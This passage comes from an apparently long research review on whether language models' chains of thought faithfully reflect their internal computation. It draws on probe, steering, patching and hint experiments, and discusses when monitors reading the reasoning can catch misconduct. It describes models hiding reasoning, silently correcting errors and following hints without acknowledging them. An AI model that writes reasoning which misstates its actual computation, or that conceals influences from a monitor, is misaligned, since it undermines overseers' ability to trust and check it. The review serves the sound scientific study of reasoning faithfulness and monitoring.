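| Hidden reasoning | The probability shifts sharply, but the text gets no closer to stating the answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The readings disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
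| Silent error correction | The readings disagree for several steps, then agree again without a written correction | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The model commits at least two steps before the text states the answer | 1.4% |

They interpret the first type as a model that has already settled on an answer and goes on writing plausible reasoning. But the rule requires only that the probability stay nearly constant during a mismatch, even if it stays at zero. By their count, 85% of these detections come from chains without premature convergence, meaning the model didn't commit to an answer two or more steps ahead of the text. Many of these detections may be steps where the text already contained the answer and the lens failed to show it.

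The average probability was 0.85 in a sample of 1,704 of these steps, which suggests a settled answer, but the sample is less than 2% of the total. Every mismatch in one model, Gemma 3 27B, was of this type because of a technical feature that compresses its probabilities. Leaving that model out lowers the share only slightly, to 56.5%.

Training also changes how common each type of mismatch is. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, while contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. A monitor designed to catch one kind of mismatch might therefore miss the mismatches that a newly trained model produces.

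They also report that agreement tends to be lowest where a chain improves accuracy the most, with a correlation of −0.42 across 35 combinations of model and benchmark. Without ProsQA, the correlation is 0.09 and no longer significant. Models almost always fail on ProsQA without a chain and solve over 94% of it with one, so it would be strange if they had the answer before reasoning. The first few steps of the chain may be enough to find the answer, or the lens may be picking up the name of a category that is about to appear in the chain.

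### Removing and replacing the flagged steps

Two further tests checked whether confabulated steps matter to the answer. In the first, Li and colleagues cut 2,088 chains at such a step and asked the model for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step. This comparison isn't fair, because they chose the flagged step where the correct answer had the highest probability. Accuracy after a cut there should be high whatever the later steps contribute.

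Cutting one or two steps away from the flagged step is a better comparison, and it shrinks the advantage of cutting at the flagged step to 2.8 points. The advantage was about 8 points on two sets of short logic and tracking puzzles, but there was none on competition maths or GPQA-Diamond.

In the second test, they kept the rest of the chain but replaced the flagged step with text of the same length from another question's chain. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which chance could explain, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a random other step. So the flagged steps seem to matter less. But a 2-point loss is also small, which suggests that these chains contain a lot of repetition and that the model can recover from the loss of almost any single step. On one set of logic problems, however, replacing a flagged step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

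### How often a forced answer changes

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* makes its basic measurements without a probe or lens. The researchers forced the model to answer before the chain of thought and after every step, found the last point at which the answer changed, and counted the tokens after it. The results for Qwen3-4B are below, with smoothed figures, which ignore brief changes, in brackets.

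| Task | Answer never changes | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% (67%) | 555 (867) |
| Maths with a numerical answer | 19% (24%) | 847 (1,193) |
| Writing a search query | 54% (63%) | 148 (107) |
| Choosing a tool | 98% (99%) | 647 (856) |

The paper's main result is that the model's answer changes in only 32% of queries, and that it then writes another 760 tokens on average. The table shows that this depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Choosing a tool from a list hardly requires reasoning, while on maths the answer changed at least once in about four out of five cases. The token counts seem to leave out questions on which the answer never changed, since for those the whole chain of reasoning would count as coming after the decision. If so, the token count for tool choice is based on about 20 questions.

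The researchers repeated the test on three harder benchmarks. The answer never changed in 36% of cases on GPQA-Diamond, 27% on AIME maths problems, and 39% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. The model got only 5% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions right, so a stable answer there was often a wrong guess. Before smoothing, 46% of tokens came after the last change on GPQA-Diamond, but only 16% did on AIME.

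While a chain is still being written, nobody can know whether the latest change in the forced answer will be the last. The researchers therefore trained a probe to predict whether the current forced answer would match the final one, and stopped the chain when the probe was confident enough. With one probe for all tasks, Qwen3-4B used about 500 fewer tokens per question, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points on maths and 2.0 on multiple choice. Skipping the reasoning entirely lowered accuracy by 60 points on maths and 15 on multiple choice. Much of the chain may be unnecessary, but the early part is clearly needed for maths.

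### Predicting and steering the answer before the chain

A probe can sometimes find a model's final answer before the model writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, on anachronisms, sport, social norms and logical deduction. For example, they judged whether a sentence about an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism.

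The researchers took the hidden state at the last token before the chain, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged it over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

> **w** = average hidden state before "yes" − average hidden state before "no"

They scored each new question by how closely its hidden state pointed along **w**. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing. This was at least 0.99 for anachronisms and social norms in nearly every model, between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction.

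To test whether this direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of **w** to the hidden states while the model wrote its chain, a method called steering. In every model, this flipped more answers than adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to **w**. The difference was largest in the two biggest models. Strong random vectors flipped up to about half the answers, as expected if the model were guessing.

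The steered chains often changed to fit the new answer. In one, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible now wrote that he was a basketball player. In others, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. But of the 200 flipped chains that the researchers had an AI judge re-label, 108 had originally been labeled as having both false premises and a faulty conclusion, so many flips came with general confusion.

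The steering also continued while the model wrote its answer, so it could have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no" without changing any answer settled before the chain of thought. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this. To rule it out, they would have to stop steering before the final answer. They also think the probe detects general ideas such as "impossible" rather than a stored answer. A model could represent that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima without having settled on an answer.

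The results differed for GPT-OSS-20B, the only tested model trained specifically for reasoning. The probe predicted its answers much less well, except on anachronisms, and steering had little more effect than random vectors. Early prediction and steering may therefore be less of a concern for reasoning models on these tasks, though a different probe found early answers in two such models, R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on questions of fact.

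### Does an early answer mean the reasoning goes unused?

A model may have an answer early but could still change it, so an early answer doesn't prove that the model's reasoning goes unused. Early stopping provides some evidence that it does, since long stretches of text can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

The best evidence for this comes from another test by Cox and colleagues. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its chain with three dots. The answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they supplied a subtly wrong chain instead, the answer changed in 52% to 78% of cases on the anachronism questions, where the early probe was almost perfect. The models didn't need a chain to answer these questions, but they often followed one that led to a different answer. On social norms, where early prediction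 was just as good, a wrong chain changed the answer only 10% to 38% of the time. How well a probe predicts the answer early evidently doesn't determine how much the chain can affect it.

Later steps may also check an answer. In the running example, a model might write "A = 6" and then add "check: 6 − 1 = 5, and 2 + 3 = 5". The check changes nothing because the answer is right, but it could have caught the mistake if the model had first written "A = 7". A researcher who looks only at the chain with the right answer would think the check was useless.

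Li and colleagues considered this objection. In 314 chains, they found that the model's answer never changed during a confabulated step, and argued that real checking would have produced at least a few corrections. But a step counts as confabulated only if the answer's probability barely moves. A check that corrected the answer would almost certainly fall into another category, so the result more or less follows from the definition.

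Another of their experiments shows that text written after an answer can still change it, for better or worse. At the end of the chain of thought, they added a request to verify each step, then let the model continue. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 77.5% on 40 logical deduction problems, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.5% to 65% on another set of logic problems. Because the models were prompted to check their work, the experiment doesn't show how often they do so unprompted.

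Later steps could also make an answer more stable. Most changes in Qwen3-4B's forced answers on maths problems were part of flips that soon reversed, so a correct answer at one cut may be gone at the next. Even when the top answer stays the same, its probability might rise from 0.4 to 0.95, which a count of changed answers would not show.

Post-hoc reasoning is not always unfaithful, as Lanham and colleagues pointed out. A model might work out 2 + 3 and 1 + 5 before it writes anything, then write down the same two steps. The text would come too late to produce the answer but would still describe how the model reached it. Forced answering can't distinguish this case from one where the written reasoning is unrelated to the earlier computation.

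Early stopping measures only the net effect of later steps, which is the share of wrong early answers they correct minus the share of right ones they spoil. If stopping early lowers accuracy by two percentage points, later steps could be correcting 2% of answers and spoiling none, or correcting 12% and spoiling 10%. Measuring what later steps contribute requires counting corrected and spoiled answers separately. Later steps do seem to spoil some answers. When Boppana and colleagues stopped GPT-OSS early on GPQA-Diamond, the probe's answers were sometimes more accurate than those the model gave after finishing its chain.

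## What a mismatch shows

If a chain of thought gives B as 6 and a probe reads 5, the disagreement alone doesn't reveal what went wrong. The model may have written the wrong digit by chance, corrected itself without saying so, or never used B at all. The probe may also be wrong. Most mismatches have one of six explanations:

- Slip in writing: the model favours 5, but the random choice of tokens picks 6.
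- Stale value: the model repeats a value of B from before an update.
- Recomputation: the model works B out again instead of using the written value.
- Shortcut: the model reaches the answer without B.
- Unwritten reasoning: the model does or corrects a step in its hidden states and leaves it out of the text.
- Faulty measurement: the query, probe or patch gives a misleading reading.

| Mismatch | Example | Competing explanations | Test that separates them |
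|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and elicited | The chain has "B = 5" and the model replies 6 | Stale value or a number from a nearby line; recomputation when asked; unclear query | Plant "B = 8" and ask in several wordings. A reply of 8 means the model reads the line, 5 means it recomputes, and replies that vary with the wording point to the query |
| Stated and decoded | The chain has "B = 6" and the probe reads 5 | Slip in writing; unwritten reasoning; a probe that adds the inputs itself | Compare the model's probabilities for 5 and 6 just before the digit; train a second probe on the input digits alone |
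| Stated and used | The chain has "B = 6", then "A = 1 + 5" | Slip in writing; recomputation; shortcut; unwritten correction | Check the probabilities, then change the sum in the question, the sum in the chain and the line "A = 1 + 5", one at a time |
| Elicited and decoded | The model replies 6 and the probe reads 5 | Disruptive query; partial information that doesn't reach the output; faulty probe | Let an uninterrupted copy write B, and check whether 5 is the model's second choice |
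| Elicited and used | The model replies 5, then continues "A = 1 + 7" | Recomputation when asked; stale value | Change only the sum in the question and see whether the reply, the continuation or both change |
| Decoded and used | The probe reads 5, but replacing that value changes nothing | Leftover value; later recomputation; shortcut; patch in the wrong place | Repeat the patch where it should work, such as at the written digit, then try more positions and layers |

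Testing for faulty measurement first makes sense because the other explanations assume the readings are right. A probe may have picked up traces of the 2 and the 3, or a model may have worked out its reply only when asked.

### One mismatch, step by step

Suppose a model solves the running example like this:

> B = 2 + 3, B = 6, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

The stated value of B is 6, but the next line suggests that the model used 5. The researcher has to explain both numbers.

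To explain the 6, the researcher looks at the model's probabilities just after "B =". If 5 has a probability of 0.7 and 6 has 0.2, the 6 was a slip, and the error should disappear when the model always writes its most likely token. If 6 has the highest probability, the model either added wrongly or confused B with A, which is also 6. Changing the first equation to "A = 2 + B" helps distinguish these two errors. This makes A equal 7, so confusion should produce "B = 7", while an adding mistake should still produce "B = 6".

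For the 5, the researcher cuts the original chain after "B = 6", makes one change, and lets the model continue:

| Change | Next line | Likely source of B |
|---|---|---|
| The question has "B = 2 + 2" | A = 1 + 4 | The question |
| The chain has "B = 2 + 5" | A = 1 + 7 | The sum restated in the chain |
| The chain has "B = 8" in place of "B = 6" | A = 1 + 8 | The written value |

The last result would be surprising because it would mean that the model normally follows the written value and that the original 5 may have been a second slip. Each edit also adds a contradiction, which can change what the model attends to, so the researcher should repeat the test, changing the question and the restated sum together.

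If the 5 came from the restated sum, the model may have added 2 and 3 again or reused a 5 it had already computed there. Editing the text can't distinguish these two cases, because it changes both the operands and any stored result. Merin's clamp could, because it changes the stored result but not the operands.

Even then, the model might have worked out 6 directly from the question and written "A = 1 + 5" to fit. If the researcher changes the line to "A = 1 + 8" and the model answers 9, the answer depends on the line. If it still answers 6, the researcher can run the model without any written reasoning to see whether it could have reached 6 directly from the question. An unwritten correction is the best explanation only if the model clearly favoured 6 when it wrote B, then reliably switched to 5, and the final answer depended on that 5.

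### Probes that detect arithmetic errors

The best evidence that hidden states can contain more than the text about an intermediate value comes from Sun and colleagues. Their probes, as described earlier, could often read the first digit of a correct sum when Gemma 2 2B was about to write a wrong one. Several kinds of probe worked. One of the simplest places the ten digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and converts the hidden state **h** into an angle:

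> θ = angle of the point (**w**₂ · **h**, **w**₁ · **h**)
>
> decoded digit = 10 × θ / 2π

This probe has only two sets of weights, **w**₁ and **w**₂, but on plain sums it did about as well as a small neural network. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line did badly.

To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues tested probes at layer 5 of the model's 26 layers. These could read each digit of the two operands with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the sum became readable only in much later layers. If the probes could add, they should have been able to compute the sum at layer 5. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the probes weren't adding, because each one learned from only about 560 sums, and later layers might arrange the operands in a way that makes them easier to add. Merin's test against a plain record of the input digits would be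 stricter.

The researchers then built error detectors. One version uses two probes, one for the digit the model is about to write and one for the correct digit, and reports an error when their outputs differ. Most detectors were right more than 90% of the time on plain sums, where guessing would give 50%. They were right 80% to 90% of the time on the intermediate steps of word problems. Detectors trained only on plain sums did almost as well on the word problems, at about 85%, which suggests that the model represents the numbers similarly in both.

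In another test, on 685 intermediate steps, a detector flagged 200 as wrong, and 178 of them were. The researchers then added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. With the best wordings, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors and left the 22 correct steps unchanged. The hidden states were therefore a good guide to whether a step was wrong, but prompting the model to try again rarely produced the right number. This fits the researchers' view that the probes sharpen partial information, and is evidence against the idea that the model already has the correct sum and merely fails to write it.

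The main experiments cover one small model and only the first digit of each sum, and every step had to follow a fixed format. The results also don't show that later steps use the correct digit.

### Moving hidden states from a chain into a direct answer

Two patching studies from 2026 make a bigger claim, but it is about the final answer. One of them, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 school maths problems. It then patched single hidden states from each chain of thought into the last token of a prompt that told the model to give only the answer.

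| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a chain | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct without a chain | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The result in the last row partly reflects a lenient test. The researchers patched every token of the chain at about half the layers, roughly 3,000 patches per problem in Llama, and counted a chain as a success if any one patch worked. At least one patch worked in 205 of Llama's 211 failed chains, but in the median case only 8% of patches did.

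On 100 problems, the researchers replaced each of about 65,000 successful patches with a random vector of the same length, and about 21% still produced the right answer. The other 79% failed, so the content of the hidden state clearly matters. But with hundreds of successful patches per problem, some problems would probably count as solved even if every patch were a random vector.

Interpreting the result depends even more on what the model wrote after a patch. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a number. One problem was to find how many days bamboo that is 20 feet tall and grows 30 inches a day will take to reach 600 inches. The original chain didn't subtract the current height and answered 20 days. After a patch from the word "find", the model converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted that from 600, divided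 by 30 and got 12. The patched state needn't have contained 12, because it may only have made the model start reasoning again, despite the instruction not to.

Other details support this reading. Patches from early in the chain worked more often than late ones, although a late state should be more likely to contain a finished answer. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 19% for patches from the written results of calculations. In Qwen the gap was wider, at 47% and 12%. So the hidden states where a chain writes its intermediate values were among the less useful ones for recovering the final answer.

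*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extends the method to 25 tasks with the same models. For each question, the researchers averaged the hidden states whose patches had worked and those whose patches had failed, then combined the averages:

> direction = average of successful states − 0.5 × average of failed states

They ran the question again without a chain and rotated the last hidden state of the prompt to point in this direction. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. With a chain, it was 69% in Llama and 77% in Qwen. The models wrote about 19 tokens per question, around a tenth of the usual length. Of the questions that each model had got wrong both with and without a chain, the method gave the right answer on 64% for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

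However, the researchers needed the correct answer to decide which patches had worked. Most of the 25 tasks offer a few fixed options, such as "yes" and "no", so a successful state may simply favour the right option. Averaging many of these states would produce a direction that pushes the model towards that option. A useful control would build directions in the same way from patches that gave a particular wrong answer. If these made the model choose the wrong answer just as reliably, the main result would show that the model is easy to steer, not that its chain contained the solution.

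The researchers also applied each task's average direction to every question in that task, but accuracy didn't improve (46% and 50%). A network trained to predict the direction from the question alone didn't help either. Nobody can yet use the method to get an answer they don't already have. Neither patching study tests whether a particular intermediate value, like B, is present.

### Correct outputs and wrong variables

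Gao and colleagues compared final answers with intermediate values more directly. For *CoRE*, they asked eight models to predict the output of Python programs and, separately, the values of variables partway through. One sample function goes through a list, multiplies each number after the first by a factor, adds the previous number and keeps the last digit. For the list 1, 5, 9 and a factor of 2, the second number becomes the last digit of 5 × 2 + 1, which is 1. The models had to give this value, which the function computes in the second round of its loop.

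For outputs, they gave credit for a problem only if the model was right about every version of the program on every test input. For intermediate values, they used the average share of questions the model got right.

| Model | Outputs, answer only | Intermediate, answer only | Outputs, step by step | Intermediate, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.62 | 18.96 | 87.91 | 64.93 |
| o3 | 83.52 | 9.73 | 82.42 | 67.60 |
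| Gemini-2.5 | 41.76 | 27.73 | 51.65 | 64.74 |
| Claude-4.5 | 65.93 | 62.40 | 68.13 | 64.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.04 | 67.95 | 64.84 | 64.76 |
| Claude-3.7 | 12.09 | 61.90 | 56.04 | 63.00 |

Gao and colleagues call the pattern in GPT-5 superficial execution, where a model gets the output right without correctly working out the intermediate values. But the pattern isn't general. For four of the eight models, all from Anthropic and DeepSeek, asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the intermediate score. Claude-3.7 shows almost the reverse of superficial execution, with poor outputs and much better intermediate values.

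It would be strange if GPT-5 and o3 were really so much worse than Claude-3.7 at following a variable. Their low scores could come partly from how they responded to the short prompt, for example by giving the program's output instead of the variable. This is hard to check because the paper prints answering prompts only for outputs. GPT-5 and o3 are also reasoning models and may have reasoned privately, even when prompted only for an answer.

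A more basic limit of the design is that the model processes the program twice, once to predict the output and once to report a variable. Its answer about the variable shows what it can work out when asked, not what it held while predicting the output. For example, if a program sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours, a model could recognise that the program sorts and give the sorted list without simulating any swaps. When asked for the list after the third swap, it has to do a different and longer calculation, and may fail. The reverse can also happen, if a model can follow one variable when asked but loses track of it while working out the whole program.

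If a model gives the right output for a program but the wrong value for a variable, that is not a mismatch in the sense used here, because the two answers are about different quantities. To test for a mismatch, a researcher would have to stop the model partway through a written trace of the program, ask for a variable's value, and compare the answer with the trace.

Another solution is to design tasks where a model's output can reveal which intermediate computations must have happened. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues on such tasks, but warns that these tests are tied to particular tasks and may not generalise.

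### What agreement leaves open

Even if all four values of B are 5, this doesn't show how the model got 5. It may have added 2 and 3, retrieved a memorized sum, or combined several rough estimates.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that this gap is built into written reasoning. It compares a language model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person reads the board, thinks, and adds one word. The board has to contain whatever the person needs to continue, but it doesn't have to explain how they worked anything out. In computing terms, the text is the state of the process, meaning the information the next step starts from.

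Their main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from multiplying the earlier ones in pairs and adding the products:

> 42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1

A program that calculates 42 this way needs all the earlier numbers. Another formula needs only the latest number and its position in the sequence, and at this point it multiplies 14 by 3. Programs using either formula would write the same list, so the list doesn't show which formula a program used. Changing the 5 to a 6 would distinguish the two formulas, because the next number would become 44 under the first and stay 42 under the second. Interventions can therefore show whether a model uses a value and also reveal something about how it calculates one.

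Levy and colleagues also point out that written values may not mean what they appear to mean. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would still calculate correctly. A language model could do the same in principle, but when Zhu and colleagues edited a model's written digits in simple arithmetic, the result usually changed as ordinary arithmetic predicts. That model's written numbers therefore seem to have their ordinary meaning, though the same may not be true of a phrase like "let me reconsider".

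A model that works out B while reading the question can still use it later without writing it down. The whiteboard comparison is misleading on this point, because it implies that anything the person doesn't write down is lost.

### Are imperfect chains still worth reading?

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain as an explanation without further checks. Besides the silently corrected triangle, they rely mostly on experiments where something in the prompt influences the final answer. In one, researchers arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct answer was always in the same position. Two early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their chains never mentioned the pattern. In another, the prompt contained a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about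 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short description of a large computation has to leave things out. They gave three small Llama and Gemma models hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the chains didn't mention it. But many of these chains passed other tests. For at least half of those they could examine from Llama 3.2 3B, training the model to forget a step in the chain changed its answer.

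They also sampled many chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one in 16 would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance was about 90% in Gemma 3 4B. They take this as a sign that many chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. That is weak evidence, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of samples even if mentions are rare. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains. Someone monitoring a model usually sees only one chain. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

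The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is still useful for intermediate values. A chain that goes straight to "A = 6" without mentioning B is incomplete. If it instead gives "B = 6" when the model used 5, it is unfaithful, because it misstates the calculation and a need for brevity can't explain the error.

Newer experiments suggest that chains of thought are more informative when the model has to do difficult work. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer. They planted hints towards a wrong answer. A simple hint gave the wrong answer in a tag, while a complex hint gave a rule that the model had to work through to find that answer. They counted how often a model followed the hint without mentioning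 it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint.

With simple hints, the excess ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but almost always said so. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, though it received a different kind of complex hint. The overall drop supports the argument that a model has to write down a calculation it can't do in a single forward pass. The models may also have been less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly, and Dhoot and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

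In further tests, the models usually mentioned complex hints even when they could have worked them out without writing. That is encouraging for monitoring, but it means the models mention some hints out of habit rather than necessity, and further training could remove that habit. Training the open model OLMo 3 on preferred answers made it follow fewer hints, but it failed to mention a larger share of those it did follow.

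The written reasoning is also more informative than the answer users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when the reasoning of open-weight models acknowledged a misleading hint, the answer left it out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. A monitor that reads the reasoning would therefore catch many cases of influence that a reader of the answer would miss, but it would not catch every case.

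These experiments all concern hints and final answers, so they provide little evidence about how often the B a model states differs from the one it uses. They suggest that the two sides are partly arguing about different uses of written reasoning. Silent corrections are a serious problem for an engineer tracing a fault, but a monitor looking for signs of misconduct can tolerate a wrong B as long as the plan appears somewhere in the text.

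The evidence for acting on suspicious written reasoning is much stronger than the evidence for trusting reasoning that looks clean. Clean reasoning is most reassuring when the model couldn't have done the harmful work without writing it down, and models differ in how much they need to write down. On many-digit multiplication, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but by at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. The same clean reasoning would therefore be better evidence about GPT-5.5 than about Opus.
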